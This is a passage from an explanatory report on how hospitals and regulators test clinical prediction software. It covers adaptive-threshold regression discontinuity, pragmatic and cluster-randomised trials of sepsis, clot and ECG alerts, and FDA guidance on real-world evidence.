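Standard regression discontinuity assumes that the model and threshold stay fixed, but hospitals refit models and adjust thresholds. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a heart disease prevention programme at a predicted risk of 10% in January and 18% in June. A patient with a 15% risk is above the threshold in January but below it in June. Researchers could measure each patient's distance from the threshold in use at the time and pool the results, but patients just above the threshold would then have a risk of about 10% in January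 and about 18% in June.

A less obvious problem is that earlier patients can affect later ones. If the clinic raises its threshold because too many people were referred in the spring, whether a patient is referred in June depends partly on who came before. Statisticians call this interference, and the usual method assumes it does not happen.

Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, deal with both problems by calculating counterfactual risks, the scores that each patient would have received under the models and thresholds that applied to other patients. Two patients with the same full set of scores are comparable even if they came at different times. The estimate takes three steps:

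1. Model the outcome from the set of scores, separately for patients with and without the intervention. The set is long, but most of its variation usually fits into a few summary numbers because models change slowly.
2. Use this model to predict each patient's outcome both with and without the intervention.
3. Average the difference over patients whose scores under the current model are close to the current threshold.

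The method was tested in simulations using the characteristics of people in a national US health survey. In one, the referral threshold was 10% for the first 400 patients, then was adjusted after every 100 to keep referrals at 30%, and rose to about 18%. For the 3,000th patient, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), compared with a true figure of 24.7. In another, the estimated effect of a drug on cholesterol was −2.0 mg/dL and the true effect was −1.7, well within the margin of error.

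The simulation assumes that everyone above the threshold gets the intervention and nobody below it does, which suits an automatic referral better than a sepsis alert that a nurse can dismiss. The hospital must also recompute every patient's score under every version of the model, so it must keep each old model, its thresholds and the inputs. A hospital that runs a supplier's proprietary model would have to secure access to these before the first update.

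### Benefit compared with the alert already in place

All of these designs also require researchers to state what they are comparing the new model with. Hospitals that install a sepsis model often already have a simpler alert, which fires when a patient meets fixed rules such as a fast heart rate together with a fever. If the old alert prompts timely treatment for 300 of 1,000 patients with sepsis and the new model does so for 320, switching brings timely treatment to 20 more patients, even though the new model looks valuable compared with no alert. The new model could still be better than no alert if a study found no difference between it and the old one.

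Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model might have done poorly in such a comparison, since Schertz and colleagues found that it turned positive later than two older scores. Researchers would have to include every visit in both periods. If they studied only patients who triggered an alert, they would be comparing the different groups of patients that each rule selects. If a rule flags 2,000 people, many of them mildly ill, and a model flags 1,000 sicker ones, survival will seem better with the rule.

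The same question applies to the Epic Deterioration Index. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters, and NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, outperformed the Epic index. At their high-risk thresholds, NEWS gave a median of eight hours' warning and the Epic index one hour. The share of alerts that were correct was at least 20% higher for NEWS in relative terms. These accuracy results don't show which score would save more lives, but a rapid response team that receives NEWS alerts on its phones might do as well as the teams in New Jersey, or better. Testing that would require comparing the two alerts with the same training, messages and teams.

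## Pragmatic trials and what they add

If a hospital decides at random which patients or wards get an alert, the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Researchers then avoid the weak point of the non-randomised designs, which is having to measure every reason why one group might do better. Few prediction models have had such a trial. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched five databases for studies of AI tools that clinicians used in the live care of adults in general medicine. They found nine studies, of which six were randomised, and only one of the six had deaths as its main outcome.

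### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

An explanatory trial tests whether an intervention works under favourable conditions, while a pragmatic trial tests whether it works in ordinary care. Most trials fall somewhere between the two. Trial designers can use the PRECIS-2 tool to score a trial on nine domains, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). The table applies five of these domains to a sepsis alert.

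| Domain | Explanatory | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with a likely infection and no other serious illness | Every adult the software scores |
| Setting | One teaching hospital with a research team | Ordinary hospitals, including small ones |
| Staff | A trained sepsis nurse answers every alert | Ward nurses answer alerts alongside their other work |
| Follow-up | Researchers examine patients at fixed times | Researchers read the routine record |
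| Outcome | A panel dates the onset of sepsis from the full chart | Death, or days spent in hospital |

The other four domains cover recruitment, how strictly the protocol controls what staff do, how strictly it controls what patients do, and whether the analysis includes everyone randomised. A trial can be pragmatic in one domain and explanatory in another. EQUAL, the Dutch watch trial, monitored patients in their daily lives, but trained nurses checked every recording.

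A tightly controlled study can measure a model's accuracy without the distortions of ordinary care. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a Swedish trial that randomised 305 patients. The algorithm made predictions for all of them but showed alerts for only one group, and study staff did not know which group. Predictions for the other group could then be compared with outcomes that the alerts had not changed.

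A controlled study can also make sure that staff respond. In the earlier example of 1,000 sepsis deaths, the alert prevented 36. It would prevent 60 if a protocol ensured that clinicians saw every alert in time and staff delivered every treatment ordered. A hospital that relied on the figure of 60 would prevent fewer deaths than it expected, because its own staff would miss some alerts. But if even the controlled study found no benefit, the hospital would know that better follow-through was unlikely to help. A pragmatic trial gives the hospital a realistic figure, but a null result from one has many more possible explanations.

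### Running a trial inside the health record

A hospital can run most of a trial with the software it already uses for care. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports one such trial, CLOT, which took place at a children's hospital in Nashville and tested a model that predicts blood clots in young patients.

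1. When a doctor ordered an admission, a rule in the Epic record drew a random number and saved the patient's group. Clinicians did not see this happen.
2. The software calculated a clot risk for every patient in both groups on admission and once a day afterwards.
3. In the intervention group, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) reviewed patients whose risk reached 2.5% and advised their doctors in person or by phone. In the control group, the score stayed hidden.
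4. Researchers took diagnoses and drug orders from the record.

The trial covered 17,427 hospitalisations in 15 months with little outside funding. An ethics board waived individual consent because the risk was minimal and asking every patient was impractical. Walker and colleagues measured the model's accuracy only in the control group, which also served as a hold-out set, because the advice could have changed outcomes in the other group.

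Other trials randomise differently. In VTE-AI, a trial of clot alerts for adults, the software assigns groups by applying a scrambling formula (a hash) to the patient's record number and admission date. The result is unpredictable but always the same for a given admission, so a patient cannot switch groups during a stay. mPROVEN, a trial of opioid overdose alerts, randomises whole primary care practices. It enrols a patient at the first visit that triggers an alert or, in practices without alerts, at the first visit that would have triggered one. This keeps the comparison fair, because patients who trigger alerts are sicker than average.

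Randomisation does not correct errors in the record. Suppose an alert cuts sepsis from 3% of patients to 2.4%, a relative fall of 20%. With the outcome label from the earlier example, which catches 80% of cases and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else, the recorded rates would be 3.4% and 2.9%, a relative fall of only 14%. Errors that are equally common in both groups usually make a benefit look smaller, as they do here, but errors that are more common in one group can create an effect that doesn't exist.

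### The cost of randomising clinicians or clinics

A trial can randomise patients, clinicians, wards or clinics. Randomising clinicians, wards or clinics (cluster randomisation) makes each patient less informative, because patients in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if patients in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same outcome.

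Suppose each clinician treats m patients, and σ² is the variance of a single patient's outcome. The variance of the sum of the m outcomes includes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the clinician's average:

variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If patients' outcomes were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The term in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which clustering increases that variance. With 100 patients per clinician and ρ = 0.02, it is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. A trial with 5,000 patients then provides as much information as one with about 1,680 patients randomised individually.

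Adding more patients per clinician does little to increase the effective sample size. If the 50 clinicians in this example treated 200 patients each, the 10,000 patients would give an effective sample size of about 2,010. However many patients these clinicians treated, it could not exceed 2,500, the number of clinicians divided by ρ. Spreading the original 5,000 patients over 100 clinicians would give a larger effective sample size, about 2,530.

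The design effect varies widely between trials. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, 2026) assumes about eight patients per practice and a ρ of 0.01. This gives a design effect of 1.07, so the planned 800 patients are equivalent to about 750 independent patients. CONCERN, a trial of a warning system for deteriorating patients, randomised 74 hospital units with an average of about 820 stays each. If ρ were also 0.01, the design effect would be 9.2, and the 60,893 stays would be equivalent to about 6,600 independent stays.

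### Clinicians who learn from the alerts

Researchers accept this drawback to avoid contamination, in which clinicians learn from the alerts and treat control patients differently. Suppose an alert raises the share of high-risk patients who receive a preventive drug from 40% to 60%. If the same doctors also start giving the drug to 50% of control patients, the difference between the groups falls from 20 percentage points to 10. The trial would underestimate the alert's effect and need about four times as many patients to detect the smaller difference.

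If contamination gives control patients a share c of the effect, a trial that randomises patients needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients. With a design effect of 2.98, a trial that randomises clinicians would need fewer patients only if c were above about 42%. The choice also depends on bias, because contamination biases the estimate and clustering doesn't.

The risk of contamination depends on how much doctors learn from an alert that they can apply to other patients. Repeated reminders about clot prevention may lead a doctor to consider it for every patient, whereas an AI reading of one patient's heart tracing teaches the doctor little about the next patient's. In *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, the protocol for VTE-AI, Walsh, Long and colleagues (2025) list contamination as a limitation but expect it to be small, partly because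 doctors are not told which control patients were eligible. Walker and colleagues preferred to randomise patients rather than whole units because the doctors in CLOT often had strong opinions for or against the drugs, and those opinions could have unbalanced the groups if units had been randomised.

Randomising wards creates a different problem, because patients move between them and the sickest patients move most often. A patient may deteriorate on a ward without alerts and then go to an intensive care unit that has them.

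### Alerts that lead to more recorded diagnoses

An alert can prompt extra tests, which find disease that would otherwise go unrecorded. Suppose 100 patients in each group would develop a clot without the alert, and ordinary scanning finds 60% of clots. The alert prevents ten clots in its group, but it also prompts more scans, which find 80% of the remaining 90. The records would then contain 72 clots with the alert and 60 without it, so the alert would appear to increase clots by a fifth even though it prevented a tenth of them.

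An increase in diagnoses is welcome when the aim is to find undiagnosed disease. Taj and colleagues include a trial by Yao and colleagues, in which software read the electrocardiograms (ECGs) of 22,641 primary care patients for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Clinicians who received the results newly diagnosed the problem in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in the control group. In a trial meant to prevent disease, a higher diagnosis rate in the intervention group would look like harm.

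Researchers can limit the problem by choosing an outcome that does not depend on testing, such as death, provided they also count deaths after discharge. They can also give both groups the same scheduled tests, or at least compare how many tests each group had.

### Why accurate models have changed nothing

When a trial finds no benefit, the model, the response or the treatment may have fallen short. Researchers can often tell which by making three comparisons:

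- **The model:** check its accuracy in the control group, where the alert could not have changed outcomes.
- **The response:** compare how often high-risk patients in each group received the recommended care.
- **The treatment:** if care did change and outcomes did not, the treatment may be weak, late or given to the wrong patients.

They also need to check whether the confidence interval rules out a worthwhile benefit. If it doesn't, the trial may have been too small.

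*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports REVEAL-HF, a trial of 3,124 patients that tested whether telling clinicians a patient's risk of dying within a year would improve care. According to The Hospitalist, the alerts had no effect on any measure of clinical decisions or on outcomes. Because clinicians did not change treatment, the trial could not show whether doing so would have helped patients. Ahmad acknowledged that many clinicians may have ignored the alerts. He also told Healio (2022) that clinicians did not know what to do with the information, and that risk scores need to come with recommendations. A log of who opened the alerts would help distinguish between these explanations, as would a third group whose clinicians received a recommendation with the score.

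In the CLOT trial, clinicians did get a recommendation. Clots occurred in 58 of 8,710 control hospitalisations (0.7%) and 77 of 8,717 in the intervention group (0.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The model predicted clots well in the control group, where its C-statistic was 0.80 and it gave a high risk at some point to 50 of the 58 patients who developed clots. Doctors followed only 25.8% of the recommendations to start a blood thinner, often declining because they feared bleeding. Walker and colleagues think this low uptake was the main reason for the null result, and Walker told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the result was not a failure of the model.

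The published counts suggest that most of the loss came earlier.

| High-risk hospitalisations | Number | With a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 932 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Intervention group | 974 | 71 (7.3%) |
| – no recommendation to treat | 687 | 55 (8.0%) |
| – recommended, drug not started | 213 | 9 (4.2%) |
| – recommended, drug started | 74 | 7 (9.5%) |

The haematologists worked only on weekdays, so they reviewed 490 of the 974 patients. They judged 203 of those unsuitable for the drug, for example because of extreme prematurity or a high risk of bleeding. They recommended it for the other 287, who had only 16 of the group's 77 clots. Even if doctors had followed every recommendation and the drug had prevented all 16, 61 clots would have remained, more than in the control group. Walker and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a 40% fall, which these recommendations could not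 have produced.

The treatment may also have been inadequate. Seven of the 74 treated patients developed clots, and Walker and colleagues note that clots around central lines may need higher doses. But the treated patients already had higher predicted risks, and after adjustment their odds of a clot could be anywhere from 0.62 to 3.5 times those of the control group. Extra scanning is unlikely to explain the excess of clots. Among the 287 patients whose doctors were told to treat, 5.6% had a clot, close to the control group's 5.4%, although the haematologists had already removed unsuitable patients from the 287.

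*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within a year. The trial randomised 76 patients in Berlin whose transplants were already working poorly. The predictions were meant to prompt doctors to discuss next steps, such as dialysis or another transplant. Over 12 months, 14 of 36 patients in the model group (39%) and 16 of 40 in the control group (40%) recalled such a conversation.

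The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but this estimate rests on about ten failed transplants. The reported sensitivity of 84% is puzzling, because ten events scored once each can only give multiples of 10%. Doctors did not use the score enough. One reported using it at every visit, and the rest used it at 30% of visits or fewer. The score was in a separate tab of the record with no alert, and some doctors saw no use for it.

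The trial also had little room to show a benefit. Osmanodja and colleagues had expected 10% to 15% of control patients to have the conversation, but 40% did. They suggest that doctors already raise the subject with patients this ill. The trial's questionnaires may also have led some patients to ask, since both groups repeatedly answered questions about choosing a treatment. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 2.64, so the trial is too small to exclude either a large benefit or a large harm.

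Better documented decisions may not change patients' outcomes in the short term. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without advice from a large language model. Reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the assisted group's notes appropriate more often than those in the control group's. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the assisted group's patients and 2.0% of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with assistance, but the confidence interval (45% lower to 8% higher) includes no effect. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the 1,000 serious warnings that experts reviewed, which may have limited any benefit. There was also little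 room for improvement, since 98% of patients did well anyway.

### An ECG alert that reduced deaths

The best-known positive result comes from Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which software estimated each patient's risk of death from their ECG. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99.

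Several features make the result credible. The researchers randomised patients individually and measured deaths, which extra testing cannot create or hide. The software sent warnings only for high-risk patients, and most of the benefit was in that group, where the hazard of death was 31% lower. The alert was also hard to miss, since doctors received a text message within minutes, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023).

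The researchers say they have yet to establish exactly how the alert reduced deaths, though high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which would be an extraordinarily large effect for a warning message. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56, so the true effect could be far smaller. The upper limit of the interval for deaths overall is also close to 1, and repeating the trial in another country would be valuable.

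### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

In two randomised trials, clinicians treated sepsis faster when they received machine-learning alerts. In a US emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 patients with sepsis to standard care or to an alert that also notified a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report that the time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours with standard care, and that patients in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in a Thai trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the control group. Earlier antibiotics are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but trials of this kind are too small to measure an effect on deaths.

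*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024) describes SCREEN, the largest trial of a sepsis alert, which covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used no machine learning and was based on qSOFA, a short bedside score. It began in silent mode on every ward, and every two months the researchers revealed it on five more wards, chosen at random. This stepped-wedge design suits a hospital that intends to give every ward the alert eventually, but the alert period comes later on average than the silent period. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the covid-19 pandemic affected the two periods unevenly. Researchers can correct for this by comparing wards with and without the alert in the same month.

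HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days fell with electronic sepsis screening, and that staff were more likely to measure lactate and order fluids after an alert. Extra lactate tests can cause more patients to be labeled as having sepsis, so deaths were a better outcome to measure than sepsis cases. The researchers also planned to track antibiotic use and infections with resistant bacteria, the likely harms of treating too many people.

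Trials of alerts for general deterioration have had conflicting results. CONCERN is based on the observation that when a patient worries nurses, they check on that patient more often and write more notes. The model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 units in four US hospitals to show the icon or not. It reported a 35.6% lower risk of death (confidence interval 22% to 47%), shorter stays and a 24.9% higher risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

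The extra transfers fit the idea that staff noticed patients earlier. But the fall in deaths is larger than the New Jersey programme achieved with phone messages to critical care teams, and three features of the analysis could have exaggerated it:

- **Only first events counted.** The analysis followed each patient until the first bad event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there would count as a transfer and not as a death. Since the icon increased transfers, it could have moved deaths out of the count without preventing them. The figures were 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without it, and the total number of deaths in each group, whatever came before them, would show how much this matters.
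- **Exclusions after randomisation.** Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who received an order for comfort care or against resuscitation before any event. If the icon prompted conversations that led to such orders, more dying patients would have left the intervention group.
- **Movement between units.** They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient could therefore deteriorate under one arm and die under the other. The usual-care arm also had 12 intensive care units and the intervention arm nine, though the analysis adjusted for time in intensive care.

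A similar display at the University of Virginia did not significantly change the number of hours free of events such as death or emergency transfer to intensive care. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) randomised 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward, in clusters, to care with or without a screen that showed how each patient's risk was changing. Staff received training but no rules for how to respond.

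The model probably had some predictive value, because patients whose score rose sharply stayed in hospital twice as long as others (6.8 days compared with 3.4). The weak point is more likely to be how clinicians responded, since the display didn't require them to do anything. But the trial can't confirm this, because clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with a display, and they tended to move sicker patients towards the displays. Keim-Malpass and colleagues removed these patients from the analysis at the time of the move, which excluded some follow-up of the patients the display might have helped most. Comparing how often staff examined patients in each group after a sharp rise in score would show whether the display changed bedside care.

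*Predicting Patient Deterioration* (Bailey and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of 19,116 patients in which a nurse manager received real-time alerts. The alerts accurately identified patients who would die or need intensive care, but sending them changed neither outcome.

### Two trials under way

mPROVEN separates the effect of a risk score from the effect of a prompt to act, which REVEAL-HF could not do. Its model uses records from UPMC, a health system centred on Pennsylvania, to predict an opioid overdose within three months. Gellad's protocol randomises primary care practices to one of three arms:

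- usual care
- a flag in the record that marks the patient as high-risk
- the flag plus prompts, which offer an order for naloxone (a drug that reverses an overdose) and ask doctors to justify risky opioid prescriptions

The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3 for safer prescribing, with one point each for a naloxone prescription, a low opioid dose, and no overlap with benzodiazepine sedatives. Gellad expects the share of patients with naloxone to be 12% under usual care, 17% with the flag and 21% with the prompts. Overdoses are too rare for a trial of this size to detect a difference, so a good result would show that clinicians responded but not whether fewer patients overdosed. A patient who receives no opioids automatically gets two points, so one whose opioids were stopped too abruptly would still score well. Emergency department visits, a secondary outcome, may reveal some of the harm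 from stopping abruptly.

The trial enrolled 798 patients for its main analysis between March and May 2025 and continued to enroll others until December 2025. Analysis began in January 2026, and Gellad expects results by mid-2027. The researchers had to shorten the main follow-up from six months to four because the record system changed in September 2025, a risk for any trial that depends on a hospital's software.

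VTE-AI tests clot prevention in adults at one urban and three rural Tennessee hospitals belonging to the university that ran CLOT. If a patient's predicted risk is above 3.6% and the record has neither an order for a preventive drug nor a reason against one, an alert appears each day when the doctor opens the orders screen. Unlike CLOT, VTE-AI doesn't depend on a specialist being at work. Under the protocol, the trial is due to run from October 2025 to September 2027, including 12 months of enrolment.

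Walsh and colleagues calculate that they need 2,236 hospital stays, optimistically assuming that the alert halves the clot rate from 4.3% to 2.2%. If doctors followed the alert for a quarter of patients, as in CLOT, the rate could fall to only about 3.2% even if the drug prevented every clot in those patients, and the trial would need about 4,700 stays in each group. The new alert repeats daily, which may persuade more doctors than CLOT's single phone call did. The hospitals had 150 to 230 eligible stays a month in earlier records, so a year would provide 1,800 to 2,760, and a null result might mean only that the trial was too small.

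### The order of testing

Silent-mode validation comes first because it is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk. It shows whether the model and its data feed work on current patients. mPROVEN ran its alerts silently in all of UPMC's primary care practices for four months, then live in two practices for another four, before any were randomised. Silent mode can also test the plan for responding to alerts. If the CLOT haematologists had spent a few months reviewing flagged patients without contacting anyone, they could have seen that most clots occurred in patients who would never get a recommendation. They could then have added weekend reviews or chosen a different target before the trial enrolled 17,000 hospitalisations.

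A small controlled study makes sense next if nobody knows whether acting on the prediction helps. It can show whether treating flagged patients promptly improves their outcomes when staff follow the plan. A hospital can skip this study if earlier trials have shown that the treatment works in similar patients, as Walsh and colleagues argue for clot prevention, which is already standard care. Skipping it is harder to justify for sepsis alerts, because antibiotics that help patients with obvious sepsis may not help patients flagged only by the software.

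A pragmatic trial is needed to establish whether patients do better when the alert is switched on in ordinary care. Its result applies only to the strategy it tested. If a hospital later refits the model, another silent test may be enough, provided it shows that the new version flags similar patients at least as accurately. If the hospital changes who receives the alert or what they are asked to do, it has reason to randomise again, because the old trial is weak evidence for the new strategy.

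## How regulators judge real-world evidence for prediction software

A company can sell prediction software in the US without running a randomised trial. The FDA usually judges such software by its accuracy, often measured on stored hospital records. Some hospital models never go through FDA review.

### Which hospital models need FDA review

A US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

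1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Programs that read ECGs fail the first condition. PREVENT comes much closer to meeting all four, because its equations are public and a doctor at a check-up has time to think about the result. A sepsis alert such as version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model is harder to place, because a nurse cannot retrace its many small decision trees and the alert calls for a quick response.

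The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Epic had already introduced its sepsis model without FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals use it. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The four conditions did not change because they are set by law. If the FDA has not reviewed a model, a hospital's own validation may be the only independent check on it, apart from any published studies.

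### Relevance and reliability

In December 2025 the FDA replaced its 2017 guidance on real-world evidence for medical devices. The new version is for companies that want to put a device on the market or extend its use, and it is not legally binding. The FDA asks them to assess whether their data are relevant (able to answer the question) and reliable (collected and processed carefully enough to trust), but it sets no scores or pass marks.

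Suppose a company tests a new sepsis score on the records of 200,000 adult visits to four teaching hospitals between 2021 and 2025. It wants to sell the score to hospitals of every kind.

| Test | What the company should show | How the sepsis study could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: availability | The records contain the inputs, the outcome and enough follow-up | Some patients go home and receive treatment for sepsis at a hospital nearby |
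| Relevance: linkage | A method chosen in advance matches the same person across sources | A patient who visited two of the hospitals counts as two people |
| Relevance: timeliness | The records reflect current care | In 2024 the hospitals began measuring lactate in every emergency patient |
| Relevance: generalisability | The sample resembles the patients who will get the score | Small community hospitals are missing |
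| Reliability: accrual | Staff captured and processed the data consistently | Monitors send blood pressure automatically at one hospital, and nurses type it in later at another |
| Reliability: quality | The company has measured gaps and errors and knows their effect | Half of the patients have no lactate result |
| Reliability: integrity | An audit trail runs from the data first received to the final analysis | The company bought a cleaned file and cannot tell which values someone corrected |

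Some of these faults would make the score look better than it is. Suppose a nurse takes a blood pressure reading at 9:00 and types it in at 10:00, and the research file keeps only the earlier time. In testing, the score then uses the reading an hour before it would be available in practice, so any alert that depends on it seems to come an hour earlier than it would. The FDA therefore asks companies to describe delays in data entry, transmission and availability.

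The FDA recommends deciding in advance how much missing data is too much, and estimating the bias if a lot is missing. Delord's check, which compares predicted with observed events in untested patients, would be one way to estimate that bias. The FDA also wants companies to consider how their exclusions affect the sample. A company using a rule like the first-hour exclusion, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, would need to justify the rule and analyze the patients it removed.

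### Why the protocol comes first

The FDA asks for a conceptual and an operational definition of each outcome. The conceptual definition is the medical idea, such as "heart attack". The operational definition specifies the time period, the codes or measurements, and the rule that combines them. The FDA notes that a small change to the operational definition, such as requiring two recorded diagnoses of a heart attack instead of one, can have a large effect on the results. For important outcomes, it suggests a study that validates the operational definition against a better data source, with passing criteria set beforehand.

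It also recommends that companies finish the protocol and analysis plan before they see any outcome results. The sepsis company could choose among three definitions of sepsis, three time horizons and two ways of handling the first hour, which makes 18 possible analyses. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition moved the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A company that ran all 18 analyses and reported only the best one would be reporting a correctly calculated but misleading figure.

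A dated protocol is a weaker safeguard for stored records than for a trial, because the outcomes already exist. The date shows when the company wrote the protocol, but not what its staff had already seen. If the company trained its model on data from the same hospitals, its staff may know a good deal about the outcomes. A silent test on new patients avoids the problem, because nobody can know the results when the company writes the protocol.

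If a device is already on the market, a company can usually analyse stored records without the FDA's permission, because the analysis does not affect anyone's care. But a study that tests safety and effectiveness in a way that influences treatment may need an investigational device exemption, which is the FDA's permission to test a device on patients.

### Evidence without identifiable patient data

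*FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA had historically required confidential data on individual patients in any application that used real-world evidence. This ruled out most large databases, whose owners remove identifying details or release only totals. Under the final guidance, companies should still try to get data on each patient, but if they can't, the FDA will consider the evidence as long as they explain how the missing detail affects the results. The change in wording is modest, since a 2023 draft already allowed for companies that could not get the data, though it did not endorse the use of de-identified or aggregated databases.

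Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, called the old practice an unnecessary barrier to using large registries of diseases such as cancer. Pooled hospital records might help the sepsis company, but cancer registries would not, because they lack hourly vital signs. Mass General Brigham had one case of sepsis among 1,397 obstetric admissions, so a database 100 times as large might have about 100 cases, enough to roughly estimate accuracy in obstetric patients.

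The drawback is that errors become harder to trace. Suppose one of the four hospitals in the example stores antibiotic times in Universal Time, five hours ahead of its local clock, and the company uses the first antibiotic as the start of sepsis. The lead time of every alert there will be overstated by five hours. A reviewer with access to charts could find the mistake by opening a few of them. With a de-identified file that has one row per patient, the reviewer could still notice that one hospital's lead times look odd, and could rerun the analysis with another label. With only pooled totals, the reviewer would see a good lead time and no sign of the error.

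PREVENT may already have this problem, if Harris and colleagues are right that the database behind its equations misses some heart attacks and strokes. Outsiders would need that database linked to other records to check whether it does.

### The 73 examples

The FDA's *Examples of Real-World Evidence Used in Medical Device Regulatory Decisions* (2026) covers 73 authorisations from fiscal years 2020 to 2025. An earlier set covered 90 from 2012 to 2019. Forty-four of the newer examples were 510(k) clearances, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Seven were De Novo decisions, for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the other 22 went through the routes for higher-risk devices or rare conditions. The FDA chose the examples from successful applications, so they do not show what kind of evidence it rejects.

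At least a dozen cases concern software that detects or predicts a condition. *Real-World Evidence*, an article by FDA officials Caños and Tarver, highlights five of them as examples of rigorous validation.

| Software | Records | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU (K200717), predicts haemodynamic instability | Stays in seven intensive care units at two hospitals | Automated labels, which the company had checked against physicians' readings |
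| Tempus ECG-Low EF (K250119), detects a weak heart | 14,924 patients at four sites | Heart ultrasound within 30 days after the ECG |
| Bunkerhill ECG-EF (K250649), detects a weak heart | 15,994 records from five sites | Heart ultrasound within 15 days of the ECG |
| SomnoMetry (K221179), scores sleep recordings | 201 patients at two sleep centres | A clinician's scoring of the same recordings |
| DeepRESP (K241960), scores sleep recordings | 2,224 full recordings, and 3,488 cut down to fewer signals | A clinician's scoring of the same recordings |

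### Predicting instability in intensive care

CLEWICU predicts haemodynamic instability, meaning failing circulation, that is severe enough to need drugs to support blood pressure or the heart. The company's summary, which Innolitics reproduces, reports a sensitivity of 60.6% and a PPV of 22.3%, or about 4.5 alerts for each correct one. Correct alerts came a median of 3.0 hours ahead, a figure that excludes the 39% of cases the software missed.

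The main weakness is the outcome label. The company built an automated tagging system, validated it against physicians, and then used it to label both the training and test data. If the system wrongly tags some type of patient as unstable, the model learns to flag those patients and the test counts the flags as correct, so the model appears more accurate than it is. The summary doesn't include a patient count, AUROC, or calibration results.

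In 2024 the FDA cleared the software for all critical care areas, with fewer inputs. The new tests used 6,534 stays from a Massachusetts system and 5,069 from MIMIC-III, a public research database. Innolitics' *CLEWICU System* reports sensitivities of 63% and 69%, and PPVs of 12% and 10%, respectively. Staff would answer eight to ten alerts for each true case, about twice as many as in the first study. The data, the inputs and probably the frequency of instability had all changed, so the lower PPV can't be attributed to any one of them. MIMIC-III covers patients from 2001 to 2012, so using it would be hard to defend under the timeliness test in the 2025 guidance.

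The FDA accepted the original performance partly because intensive care staff already watch these patients closely and the software only displays an indicator. Its rule for this type of device requires sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive values, and validation on an independent dataset. The rule does not mention calibration or require proof that patients benefit.

### Detecting a weak heart from an ECG

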